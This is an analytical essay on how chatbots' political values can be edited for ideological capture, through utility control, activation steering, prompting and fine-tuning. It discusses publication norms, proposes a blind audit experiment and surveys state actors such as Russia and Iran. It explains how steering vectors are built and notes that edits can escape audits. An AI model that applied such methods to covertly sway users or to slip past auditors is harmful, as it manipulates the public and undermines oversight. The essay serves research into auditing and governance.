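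Nate Soares supported the research but wanted it to be less open. He guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, but he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they succeeded in making AI safe. He preferred a network across organisations, whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems. He accepted that this would slow the research down.

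Some replied that interpretability tools improve mainly because many people use them, complain about them and fix small things, which a closed group can't reproduce. Others said that work too risky to publish is usually not worth doing, so researchers should think harder about which projects to choose and less about whether to publish. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) took a position closer to Soares's. They recommended safer topics where possible and compared powerful insights to the smallpox samples that a few secure laboratories still keep for research.

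Much of this applies to preference editing. Public use would improve tools for auditing chatbots as much as it improves any other software. Researchers who are uneasy about editing preferences can work on measuring them instead. Mckernon and Shovelain also raise the possibility that if cautious people leave a field, commercial researchers will carry on with less care.

Other parts of the argument carry over badly to ideological capture. Mckernon and Shovelain rate research into an AI's values as much safer than research into its plans, since developers could use an understanding of its plans to improve its planning. That ranking makes sense if the worry is powerful AI, but someone seeking ideological capture is interested in the AI's values. Sharing methods only within a trusted circle is a bigger problem. Soares could imagine AI researchers promising not to build stronger models with what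 they learned. For ideological capture, the circle would naturally include the companies that run the most popular chatbots, which are among those who are not supposed to have the methods.

### What conferences and companies ask for now

Big AI conferences now expect authors to consider the social consequences of their work, often in a short "impact statement". Ball and Hackemann think most authors don't take this seriously. They cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 statements, which found that most authors engaged superficially and stressed the benefits. They also cite interviews in which computer scientists agreed that they should consider unintended consequences but rarely did so.

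They also blame the instructions at ICML, where their own paper appeared. For work whose consequences are already well established, ICML lets authors paste in a ready-made statement that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". It also encourages authors to consider saying more, because the statement will be visible if somebody flags the paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

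Someone writing about preference editing could hardly use the ready-made statement in good faith, but the rules offer another way to avoid a full discussion of misuse. ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods and explain their decisions. It exempts them from dealing comprehensively with general-purpose methods that people might apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Other ICML guidance, apparently older, was broader and expected a discussion "whenever there are risks". The exemption seems reasonable for a new optimiser but less so for utility control, which takes a target as its input, because anyone can foresee that somebody will choose a bad one.

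NeurIPS (2026) has stronger language. Its code of ethics strongly discourages work that people could use to deny others free speech or freedom of conscience. NeurIPS also tells researchers to report whether people could use their approach to impersonate public figures and influence political processes. Taken literally, the clause on speech would discourage any method for making a chatbot refuse requests, so reviewers have to use their judgment. But NeurIPS brings in ethics reviewers mainly when ordinary reviewers flag a concern, and acceptance depends only on the ordinary review.

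Authors who want to withhold something also face pressure from conferences to publish it. NeurIPS asks for safeguards, such as conditions of access, on models with a high risk of misuse, but it also asks for enough information to let others reproduce the results. ICML considers whether code is easily available when it decides which papers to accept, so a team that withholds its code out of caution may hurt its chances of acceptance and get no credit for the caution. Neither conference's ethics rules specifically address governments or AI companies that use alignment methods for political control.

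Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more systematic approach, a code for the field with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on hazardous information. Navaie recognises that a team adopting such a code alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so conferences or funders would probably have to act together.

Some researchers already publish selectively without any such code. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how public posts can influence the answers of AI search tools. The researchers published their measurements but said they would not release their templates for generating such posts. They reasoned that manipulators can already buy this know-how, while defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix. A cautious version of *Utility Engineering* might have looked much like this.

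Companies also withhold research for reasons other than safety. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Google now holds back research it considers strategic for six months. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company also held back work that showed its own models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If those claims are right, they are a reason not to let developers decide what is too dangerous to publish, since a company would also prefer to withhold an audit that found its chatbot flattering its owner.

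### What secrecy costs

The most immediate drawback of withholding a method is that other researchers can't check it. They don't check much as it is. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one person judging them, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, but that is still low.

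Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the situation is worst where it matters most, because the evidence behind safety claims about the most advanced models is routinely not public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, compares withholding a codebase to tightly restricting an audit, and cites an argument that auditors with restricted access are more likely to miss faults. If utility control works less well than its inventors believe and nobody checks their claims, governments may waste money on it and auditors may spend their time looking for the wrong thing.

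Secrecy also makes it harder to hold companies to account. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a six-page account of the model. The lawmakers complained that the account had no substantive detail about external evaluations. Although their complaint wasn't about political bias, a company that decides what outsiders learn about its tests can also decide whether they learn about its chatbot's politics.

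Withholding methods has a further drawback, which applies more to ideological capture than to most dangerous research. A laboratory that keeps the recipe for a virus secret presumably doesn't want an epidemic, but the companies best able to develop preference-editing methods in private are also among those best placed to abuse them. If universities stopped publishing, the companies would keep whatever they had developed, and journalists would lose the descriptions from which they learn what to look for. For this reason, Ball and Hackemann ask developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors.

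### What there is to withhold in utility control

OpenAI could delay releasing GPT-2 because its weights were costly to produce and useful to anyone who had them. The weights from Mazeika and colleagues' experiment came from a small model and a cheap training run, and the model learned the preferences of a simulated American public, which nobody attempting ideological capture would particularly want. Withholding other parts of the work wouldn't help much more. The estimates below assume that the team had published everything else.

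| Part | What withholding it would cost a captor | What it would cost others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | Little, as fine-tuning towards chosen views was already public | An early warning |
| Results | Some confidence that the method is worth trying | Evidence to weigh the danger |
| Recipe | A few days of a competent engineer's time | Replication, and test models with preferences of known strength |
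| Outcomes and questions | Little, as a language model could write new ones | Audits that are comparable with each other |
| Code | Little for a company, more for a weak programmer | Easy replication |
| Retrained model | Almost nothing | An example to try audits on |

Keeping the recipe secret would probably do little to stop imitators, because its central step is a loss function that anyone with basic training in machine learning will recognise: cross-entropy, the standard way to make a model's probabilities match a set of proportions. A reader who learned only that the team had trained a model to match the vote shares of a simulated assembly would probably choose the same loss function. The penalty on side effects is less obvious, and an imitator without it might damage the model in a few training runs. But RLHF commonly includes a penalty for straying too far from the original model,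 so an experienced engineer would probably think of something similar.

The team could therefore have hidden the loss function only by hiding the idea as well, and publishing a paper about measuring preferences that never mentioned changing them. That was possible in February 2025, though it would have removed the warning along with the method. A staged release would have achieved very little, because an engineer who can reinvent the method in days is at the 2% end of the calculation above. Giving the method only to approved auditors, as the Grover team did with its weights, would have served the few who build test models. But it would also have relied on none of them describing the method to a colleague, which they could do in about one sentence. None of these options is available now, because the paper and code are already public.

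Auditors may have more reason to withhold details than the inventors of utility control do, because a developer who knows an audit's questions can train a captured model to pass it. An auditor could publish the method and some sample questions so that others can check the approach, while keeping the remaining questions private and changing them regularly. This reverses the original suggestion by keeping some of the measurements secret and publishing the recipe for utility control.

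Withholding would make more sense for a method that engineers couldn't easily work out themselves, such as one that moves a large model's politics by a chosen amount without changing anything else. Mazeika and colleagues hope that future work will improve on their simple approach, perhaps by acting on a model's internal signals. If such a method rests on a surprising idea, even a company with its own researchers might take years to find it independently, and the delay could give auditors time to prepare. But the team would have to withhold the idea as well as the code, because the GPT-2 episode showed that other people can work out the rest once they know the idea.

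## Whether preference editing achieves more than ordinary fine-tuning and prompting

System prompts and ordinary SFT are also preference editing in the broad sense. The less familiar methods, utility control and activation steering, give captors something new only to the extent that they change a model's politics more precisely, or with less damage, than those do.

The obvious test is to train two copies of a model toward the same ideological target, one by utility control and one by ordinary SFT, and compare the results. None of the studies discussed here does that. There are experiments on prompting and steering, but only some concern political values, while others concern personality, safety or reply length. The non-political experiments are only indirect evidence, because a method that makes a model more agreeable may not work equally well for shifting its position on trade unions.

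### How accurately a system prompt hits its target

Bućan and colleagues found that the system prompt explains far more of a model's political answers than the choice of model does. They also measured how well a prompt produces the political position it targets. Their 12 prompts, each 70 to 250 words long, described personas that were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, with three strengths of each. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, responded to 70 political statements, and the researchers converted the answers into positions from 0 to 100 on four axes.

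The prompts had large effects. On the axis from authority to liberty, the models averaged about 56 without a persona and about 6 with the strongest authoritarian one. They also chose the neutral answer 38% of the time without a persona, but only 2% of the time with the most radical left-wing one.

Precision was worse. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers to the most radical left-wing prompt than to the middle one. The models also tended to pair left-wing economics with progressive social views and right-wing economics with traditional ones. They rarely produced the opposite pairings, even in small follow-up tests whose prompts explicitly asked for them. A government that wants generous pensions and traditional families, which is not an unusual combination, might struggle to get both by prompting.

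Bućan and colleagues argue that prompting can't remove a limit of this kind because the limit belongs to the model, and that correcting it would take fine-tuning, intervention on internal signals or retraining. This is probably the best reason to expect preference editing to add something, but they didn't retrain a model to check. The one political comparison of prompting with SFT described earlier is a reason for caution, because the models that Paschalides and colleagues only prompted to act as progressive-left politicians voted more like the real politicians than the models they had trained to do so.

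Precision is also easy to mismeasure, because how far a model moves and how close it gets to the target can suggest different answers about which direction is easier. The strongest right-wing economic prompts moved the models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the left-wing ones. But the left-wing prompts brought the models within 8 points of their extreme, while the right-wing prompts left them 11 points short, because most of the models had started on the left. Someone trying to capture a model cares about the remaining distance, though an auditor may care more about how far the model moved.

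The models in Bućan and colleagues' study answered with a single label, so it's unclear how the same prompts would affect their essays. The researchers also didn't measure what else the personas changed, such as the quality of medical advice from a chatbot given an authoritarian persona.

### Steering a model's politics

Several teams have applied activation steering directly to models' political views. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass questionnaire to seven open-weight models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the instruction. Larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left. The researchers then steered one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, in five languages.

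They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word to another. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the signals of every head to see which heads best separated the two kinds of text, and the best head managed 90% accuracy. They picked the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total. For each one they took the difference between its average signals for liberal and conservative texts, and added a multiple of that difference while the model answered:

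$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here h is the head's output, v is the difference scaled to length one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along v. Multiplying by σ makes the push larger for heads whose output varies more. The strength α was 25 in the main experiment, so each head received a push of 25 standard deviations.

Steering the model with vectors derived from English moved its position in the intended direction for all 11 English phrasings. The same vectors also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that someone trying to capture a model wouldn't need political texts in every language. But steering made the model less reliable in some languages, so a steered chatbot could be persuasive in one language and useless in another. On the 62-statement questionnaire, steering towards liberal views in Turkish raised the average number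 of irrelevant answers and refusals from 0.6 to 32.8, and steering towards conservative views in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. The average stayed below 2 in English and Slovenian.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used steering to reduce political bias in two models of about seven billion parameters each, with prompts in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They compared a vector from one layer with an ensemble, a weighted average of vectors from five layers. The ensemble halved measured bias on social questions (elsewhere the paper gives its best result as 60%) but reduced it by less than 5% on economic ones. The single-layer vector reduced bias by up to 30% on economic questions and had almost no effect on social ones.

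These percentages are hard to trust because the main score counts keywords. On economic questions, words such as "redistribute" and "exploitation" count as left-leaning, and "free market" and "competition" as right-leaning. The score is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. A reply with two left-leaning words and no right-leaning ones gets the maximum. A reply with one of each gets zero, but so does a reply with no listed words, so "the state should own every factory" counts as neutral. Steering that only moved the model away from its usual vocabulary would look like a success. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keyword lists can miss subtle bias.

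### Steering compared with prompting

The most careful comparison of steering with prompting is about personality. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) tried to raise and lower five traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, in 14 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They made each steering vector from 500 short statements that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite. They then increased the vector's strength step by step until the model's sentences were no longer fluent, and kept the setting that worked best. They compared steering with an established method of writing personality prompts, using GPT-5.1 to score the models' replies to open-ended questions about everyday situations.

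Steering beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by between 3.6% and 16.4%. Using both beat either one alone in 13 of them. A company that controls its own chatbot can do both, so the choice between prompting and steering is slightly artificial.

An earlier study with a largely similar steering method found that prompting worked better than steering. Blas and colleagues, who found the opposite, attribute the difference to their wider search for the right steering strength. If they are correct, the result depends partly on how carefully researchers tune each method, and researchers who tune their preferred method more carefully will bias the comparison towards it.

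Traits also changed roughly linearly with the strength of their steering. In 89% of cases, a straight line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in a trait. A captor could use this kind of steering to shift a chatbot gradually, so the graded targets of utility control may not be a unique advantage. However, steering one trait also moved others, often in combinations that didn't match those psychologists find in people.

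The fluency check also misses important factual errors that steering can introduce. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write an essay about *Finding Nemo*, an animated film about a clownfish searching for his son, and steered it towards sadism for part of the essay. The model wrote that the father revels in the fear of his captive audience, which is fluent but false. An AI history tutor steered strongly towards a political view might likewise write fluent paragraphs that misrepresent events.

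### Steering compared with further training

The study with the design closest to the missing comparison comes from AI safety. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared how well DPO and three kinds of steering stopped three open-weight models from producing harmful replies to adversarial prompts. They gave each method the same number of examples from the same source.

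On the harder of two sets of such prompts, the original models gave harmful replies 41% of the time on average. DPO reduced this to 3% and the best steering method to 31%, while the other two steering methods left it at 41%. DPO also generalized best from one kind of harm to another. The best steering method sometimes matched or beat DPO when the researchers used a few well-chosen examples.

If political values behave like safety in this respect, training is the better choice for anyone with plenty of data, and steering is mainly useful to those without it. A ministry that can have a language model write ten thousand approved answers has plenty of data. The result also fits the sceptics' view that a captor doesn't need unusual techniques, though DPO differs somewhat from the ordinary SFT they discuss.

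Side effects are only comparable between edits that achieve about the same thing. On a broad test of knowledge in this study, the original models scored 65.9%, the DPO models 65.3% and the models under the best steering method 61.6%. The two weaker steering methods did no damage, with scores of 66.3% and 65.7%, but these scores are misleading on their own because the methods hardly changed the models' safety.

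### What else changes

Steering can change a model's politics unintentionally. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three small models to change how often they refused requests, made things up or showed social bias. The researchers then tested other behaviours, including how often each model agreed with left-leaning opinions. In the standard setup, they discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

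Even so, steering against made-up claims shifted models' political views, by amounts ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model. This is direct evidence about political values, although the political shift was a side effect. It also makes auditing harder, because if a chatbot moves right after an update, the company may have captured it or may have been trying to make it more accurate. Given the benchmark results, a captor also has little reason to expect that a deliberate political push would leave other behaviour unchanged.

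*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a more worrying analogy. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues made steering vectors from the difference between such a model and its original, then applied them to the original. On two collections of harmful requests, steering raised their main model's rate of harmful answers from zero to 23% and 35%, compared with 20% and 29% for the fine-tuned model. Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in the five other models they tried. Vectors from harmless fine-tuning had no comparable effect.

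This experiment did not involve installing an ideology. But the models that Graham and colleagues trained on partisan economics gave some extreme answers on race and revolution, and a captor might hope to avoid this by turning the training into a steering vector. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that the vector could reproduce the unwanted behaviour too.

Utility control's most plausible advantage over ordinary SFT is its penalty on side effects, which SFT usually lacks. However, the penalty covers only the text that the trainers choose to protect. To keep the model from becoming hostile to immigrants, they would probably have to anticipate the problem and include text about immigrants.

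### Whether the change lasts

A system prompt or a steering vector works only while the owner keeps applying it. Bućan and colleagues didn't test whether a persona set by a prompt keeps its position through a long conversation. Training changes the model itself, though later training might undo the change.

Engineers can also build some forms of steering into the parameters. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this with five open-weight models. One edit reduced the models' refusals of harmful requests, and another shortened their replies. They then gave the models ordinary further training, in one version with SFT and in another with RLHF. To measure persistence, they calculated the share of the original effect that remained:

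$$P = \frac{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{edited}}}$$

where s is the score for the behaviour. If an edit cuts the average reply from 100 words to 60, and later training brings it back to 70, then P is 30/40, or 75%.

After SFT, an average of 31% of the edit to refusals and 73% of the edit to length remained. RLHF preserved nearly all of both edits, but it used different data, so this doesn't show that RLHF itself erodes edits less. Glass and colleagues point to the content of the training data as an explanation. Only about one SFT example in a thousand showed a refusal, yet the refusal rate rose from 6% to 61%, compared with 90% before the edit. Models also varied widely in how much of the refusal edit they kept after SFT, from none in one model to 56% in another.

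Later training brought back the models' refusals but restored, on average, only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the parameters, so the models seem to refuse through a different mechanism. Somebody repairing a captured model can therefore confirm that the repair worked only by testing the model's behaviour, since checking the parameters is not enough. An investigator with a copy of the original model might still find traces of an edit that no longer has any effect.

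Guan and colleagues also tested persistence by training their models further on harmless instructions. This raised the rate of harmful replies from 3% to 44% in the DPO models and from 41% to 74% in the original models. DPO's advantage over the unedited models therefore shrank from 38 percentage points to 30, so more than three quarters of it survived even though the DPO models gave harmful replies far more often than before.

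No comparable measurement exists for political values or utility control. Persistence may not matter much to a company that has captured its own closed chatbot, since the company chooses the later training and can repeat a cheap edit after every update. It matters more when a captor releases an open-weight model and has no control over how others retrain it.

### Detection and cost

None of these experiments tested whether outsiders could find an edit. Outsiders can read a system prompt if somebody leaks it or the company publishes it, as xAI does, but training leaves no such document. Steering can leave even less evidence, because the published parameters may be identical to the original model's while the software that runs the model adds the political bias.

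A study by Guan and colleagues offers an analogy for whether an auditor needs to see inside the model. They compared how well two kinds of monitor spot harmful replies: programs that read a model's text, and *probes*, simple classifiers that read its internal signals. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one. That chance was above 99% for both text readers and between 96.5% and 98.2% for the four probes. The probes took far less compute to run.

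This is more encouraging for outsiders than Anthropic's blind audit, in which the only team without access to the model's internals failed. The results probably differ because a monitor for harmful replies checks for a known problem. A newspaper that suspects a chatbot of favouring a particular party can likewise check its answers for that bias, but it would have more trouble finding an ideology that nobody had thought to look for.

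The methods differ less in cost than one might expect. The training runs priced earlier, whether by SFT or by utility control, each cost at most about $110. A system prompt costs nothing to write, but the model has to process it in every conversation. At 100 million conversations a day, with 300 extra tokens in each and a price of ten cents per million tokens, the prompt would cost $3,000 a day, which is more per hour than any of those runs cost in total. A company with that many users could easily afford either. Steering adds almost no computing once someone has found the vector, but Blas and colleagues had to search for a long time to find a good one, and the company must also modify the software that runs its model.

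### The four methods side by side

The table shows the evidence on political values unless a cell says otherwise.

| | System prompt | Ordinary SFT | Utility control | Activation steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Strong on broad direction, weak on unusual combinations | Separates broad camps, but not neighbouring factions | 90.6% agreement with its target on new pairs of familiar outcomes | Moves a model left or right, with uneven results by topic |
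| Spread to untrained topics | Unknown | Clear: economics training shifted ten other subjects | Claimed, with little evidence | English vectors worked in four other languages; new topics unknown |
| Persistence | Ends with the prompt; long conversations unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ends with the steering; if built in, depends on later training (analogy) |
| Side effects | Unknown | Some extreme answers, little loss in mathematics | Free answers matched measured preferences less often; otherwise unknown | Unusable answers in some languages; changes in other behaviour (analogy) |
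| Ease of detection | Easy for anyone who can read the prompt, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cost | None to train, a little per conversation | Cents to about $110 | About $100 | Low to run; cost of finding a vector unknown |

Even the filled cells can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies behind them used different models, targets and tests. The 90.6% for utility control measures agreement on lettered choices, while the result for SFT on neighbouring factions comes from a political questionnaire, on which utility control might do just as badly.

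### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would start with one open-weight model and one target. The best target would be an invented party with a programme of perhaps 40 pages and an unusual mix of policies, such as high pensions, low immigration, nuclear power and strict limits on advertising. An invented party is harmless, and the model can't rely on what it knows about real ones. The unusual mix would show whether training can get the model to take positions that prompting seems not to.

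The researchers would then prepare the following versions:

- the original model with a system prompt that summarises the programme
- a model with ordinary SFT on questions and written answers
- a model with ordinary SFT on paired choices, where one letter is simply correct
- a model with utility control on the same paired choices, using graded vote shares and the penalty on side effects
- the original model with activation steering
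- a model with the same amount of training on text that has nothing to do with politics

Each training method would get the same number of tokens, the same amount of compute and the same number of attempts to find good settings. The steering vectors would come from the same text. The comparison between the third and fourth versions matters most, because they differ only in what utility control adds to ordinary SFT. If they perform equally well, utility control mainly contributes its choice of questions, which a competent engineer could write without the paper. A further version without the penalty that protects against damage would show whether any advantage comes from that penalty or from the graded targets.

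Before comparing side effects, the researchers should adjust the methods until the models they produce support the party about equally often in ordinary conversation. Otherwise the weakest edit will appear to have the fewest side effects. If a method can't reach that level, that is also a finding about its power.

Audit teams would receive the models under random labels, mixed with unedited copies, and wouldn't know the party's programme or how many models the researchers had edited. They would be able to converse with each model but not inspect it, as with a commercial chatbot. The auditors would say which models they believed somebody had edited and in what direction. Separate judges, also blind to the method, would measure three other things:

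- spread, through essays, summaries and advice on subjects missing from the training data
- lost quality, through tests of mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and attitudes that the party doesn't share
- persistence, by repeating the political tests after a long conversation and after further training on neutral text

The experiment would need several models per method, because two training runs with the same data can turn out differently. Suppose there are five per method and six audit teams, which gives 30 verdicts on each method. If auditors catch about half the edits, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

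$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

A gap would then have to be about 25 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, and somewhat larger in practice because verdicts from the same team aren't independent. At $100 each, 50 training runs would cost $5,000, so most of the budget would go to the auditors' time.

The results would also be dual-use. If auditors missed one method twice as often as another, they could use that finding to see where to improve, but a captor could use it to choose a method. The team could reasonably share the detection results with auditors first and publish the comparison of utility control with ordinary SFT immediately.

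## Which actors gain most from the published methods

The actors who gain most from a published method of preference editing are those who can follow the paper but hadn't already thought of the method. To use it for ideological capture, they also need a model that people use.

### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A simple estimate of an actor's gain from publication is its chance of being able to use a published method minus its chance of getting the method without the paper. With invented figures, a state laboratory might gain 4 percentage points (99% − 95%), a ministry with three programmers 60 (80% − 20%), and a hobbyist 9 (10% − 1%).

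The range of actors who gain from publication is wider for some kinds of knowledge than for others. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so publication helps even very capable actors. In the "script kiddie" case, a finished program performs most of the task, so publication helps even people with hardly any skill.

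An experienced engineer could probably reinvent utility control, so it is far from the Einstein case. Its public code brings it a little closer to the script-kiddie case.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication's risk by "cherry-picking the most capable actors". In the 2019 debate about text generators, it was unclear whether governments that spread disinformation had researchers who could make the same discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that even if those governments did, publication could help the many other wrongdoers who have less talent and computing power.

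This warning applies less to ideological capture than to fake news. Someone with a text generator can post fake news on a social network that already has millions of users, but someone with a retrained chatbot has to persuade people to use it. Many of the less capable actors whom a paper would help therefore still couldn't achieve ideological capture.

### An invented example

Suppose that a paper cuts the cost of capturing a chatbot from $200,000 to $50,000. All the figures in this example are invented. A state values the capture at $50 million, a political party at $100,000 and a hobbyist at $5,000. An actor changes its decision only if its value V lies between the two costs:

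$$C_{\text{after}} < V < C_{\text{before}}$$

The state gains the most money from publication, saving $150,000, while the party ends up $50,000 better off. But the state carries out a capture whether or not the methods are published, and the hobbyist never does. The party does so only after publication, so it accounts for the whole increase in the number of captures.

The published method may still help the state more by hiding the capture than by saving it money. Suppose the state gets its $50 million only if nobody notices the capture, and the method raises the chance of going unnoticed from 50% to 60%. That improvement is worth $5 million to the state, more than thirty times what it saves on the work. An actor that would have attempted capture anyway can therefore gain the most from a paper, because the method can make its edits more precise or harder to detect.

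Two changes to the example make publication look less dangerous. The first is to add the $80,000 the party might have to spend to attract users. Capture then costs it $280,000 before publication and $130,000 after, and it doesn't act in either case. The second is to reduce the saving in the original example. The paper on utility control probably saves a competent engineer a few days. If that is worth $2,000, publication changes the decision only of an actor that values capture at between $198,000 and $200,000, and there may be no such actor.

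### What the methods require

Ball and Hackemann rate three families of methods by what a user needs to apply them. Pre-training filtering removes unwanted text from the data before a model first learns from it. Post-training alignment includes SFT and RLHF, and utility control also fits here because of how it works. Inference-time control includes system prompts and classifiers that block forbidden text.

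| | Pre-training filtering | Post-training alignment | Inference-time control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The whole training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

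These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "Moderate to high" seems to overstate the computing that post-training needs, since several political fine-tuning experiments cost less than a restaurant meal. The ratings for access and expertise are more convincing.

The table omits audience, which is part of Ball and Hackemann's reason for concentrating on governments and the companies that train the original models. They say that people who fine-tune someone else's model have tight resources and "limited reach". If that is generally true, publication matters less, because the people it helps most would have hardly anyone to influence. National models are a good test of this claim, since many governments want their own chatbot but few can train a competitive one from scratch.

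### States with developers of their own

Russia is an example of a state that commands its domestic developers but lags in the technology. Its first federal AI law took effect on September 1, 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, the law creates two official categories, "sovereign" and "national", for models with at least a billion parameters. To qualify for either, a model must pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A national model may contain foreign components released under open licences, as long as a Russian developer controls them.

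Russian developers also have an audience. AI services reached 55% of Russians over 12 in September 2026, according to *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла вдвое* (Сергеева, 2026). Alisa AI, from the search company Yandex, led with 59 million monthly users, according to the same article. Domestic services account for 63% of the weekly audience, according to *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (Sostav, 2026).

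Alisa's success may owe more to distribution than to the model. According to a market study described in Vedomosti's *Алиса AI впервые вошла в топ‑3 самых популярных нейросетей в России* (2026), Alisa succeeded because Yandex built it into its search engine and consumer devices. Sanctions and censorship also help because, as the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva points out, they keep most Western chatbots out of the market.

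A company that put a retrained foreign model into that search engine would be a downstream fine-tuner with tens of millions of users. Distribution limits reach, regardless of who first trained the model, so Ball and Hackemann's claim about reach seems right for a fine-tuner with no product but wrong for one that already owns a service where people ask questions.

Even a state as forceful as Russia doesn't control its whole AI market. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the tokens on its platform for business customers in the first half of the year. The Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek processed 35%, and an open-weight OpenAI model processed 7.5%. Businesses chose the Chinese models partly because they were cheap, and a values check alone can't stop them from choosing on price.

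Russia is short of advanced chips and research talent. The Atlantic Council cites a report that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though the figure omits some shipments through other countries. Publishing a method for editing preferences does not relieve either shortage, because fine-tuning needs little computing and Russian developers who can train a model can also fine-tune one.

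The published methods might still make Russian censorship subtler. Russian models are known for refusing political questions, and users can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing. They would have more trouble noticing the bias in a model that answered fluently with the government's preferences built in. However, Russian officials don't appear to be asking for this. In April 2026, a deputy minister whose department drafted the law said that AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers, which sounds much more like a filter than a change to the model's preferences.

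The leading AI companies have authority over their own models, as well as computing power, expertise and an audience. They may not be able to edit a model's preferences precisely, as xAI's trouble with Grok suggests. They gain little from the publication of utility control because their own researchers could have developed it, but they would gain from a published method that those researchers were unlikely to discover.

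### Smaller states

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* describes a worldwide push for "AI sovereignty", meaning state control over AI models, data and computing. Ball and Hackemann cite it when they name Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran as countries where the state has reportedly intervened in AI or tried to build models that follow the government's politics. The evidence is stronger for some of these countries than for others.

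Vietnam is the clearest of the smaller cases because its rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive subjects. In Thailand, a government agency released Pathumma LLM in early 2025, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Freedom House sees a risk that the model will come to reflect Thailand's censorship of criticism of the monarchy, but reports no test showing that it does. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a scientist on the project said it was designed to work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet. That design suggests the platform is meant for users inside Iran, but it doesn't show how the model was trained.

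The plan by Russia and Belarus is openly ideological. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in Traditional Values* (2025) quotes Sergei Glazyev, an official of the two countries' Union State, as saying that foreign models leave young people "vulnerable to manipulation". The work in Belarus sounds less ambitious. According to Reform.news' *Karanik Does Not Rule Out Joint AI Model With Russia*, the head of the Belarusian Academy of Sciences said its researchers were adapting open-source language models for engineering and data analysis, and described a joint model with Russia only as a later possibility.

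This reporting shows that governments with limited technical resources want models that reflect their values. It doesn't identify any training method, so it can't show that any of these governments used research on preference editing. Open-weight models remove most of the need for computing power, which leaves expertise as the main shortage. Clear instructions and working code would therefore help a small government team more than they would help Yandex.

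A government that can block rival services has less trouble finding users for its own chatbot. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes a shutdown that kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days from February 2026. Telecommunications companies later offered access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who consented to surveillance. A domestic chatbot running on the national network would have had few rivals during the shutdown, though it's unclear how many Iranians used one.

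A small state may not need to read the paper, because it can pay someone who has. Sberbank, the state-controlled Russian bank that makes GigaChat, is marketing "sovereign AI" to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that can't afford to develop their own. In *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, Bryanski and Fabrichnaya report that a Sberbank executive told them the system would at first be slower and less clever than the leading models, "but it will align with your values".

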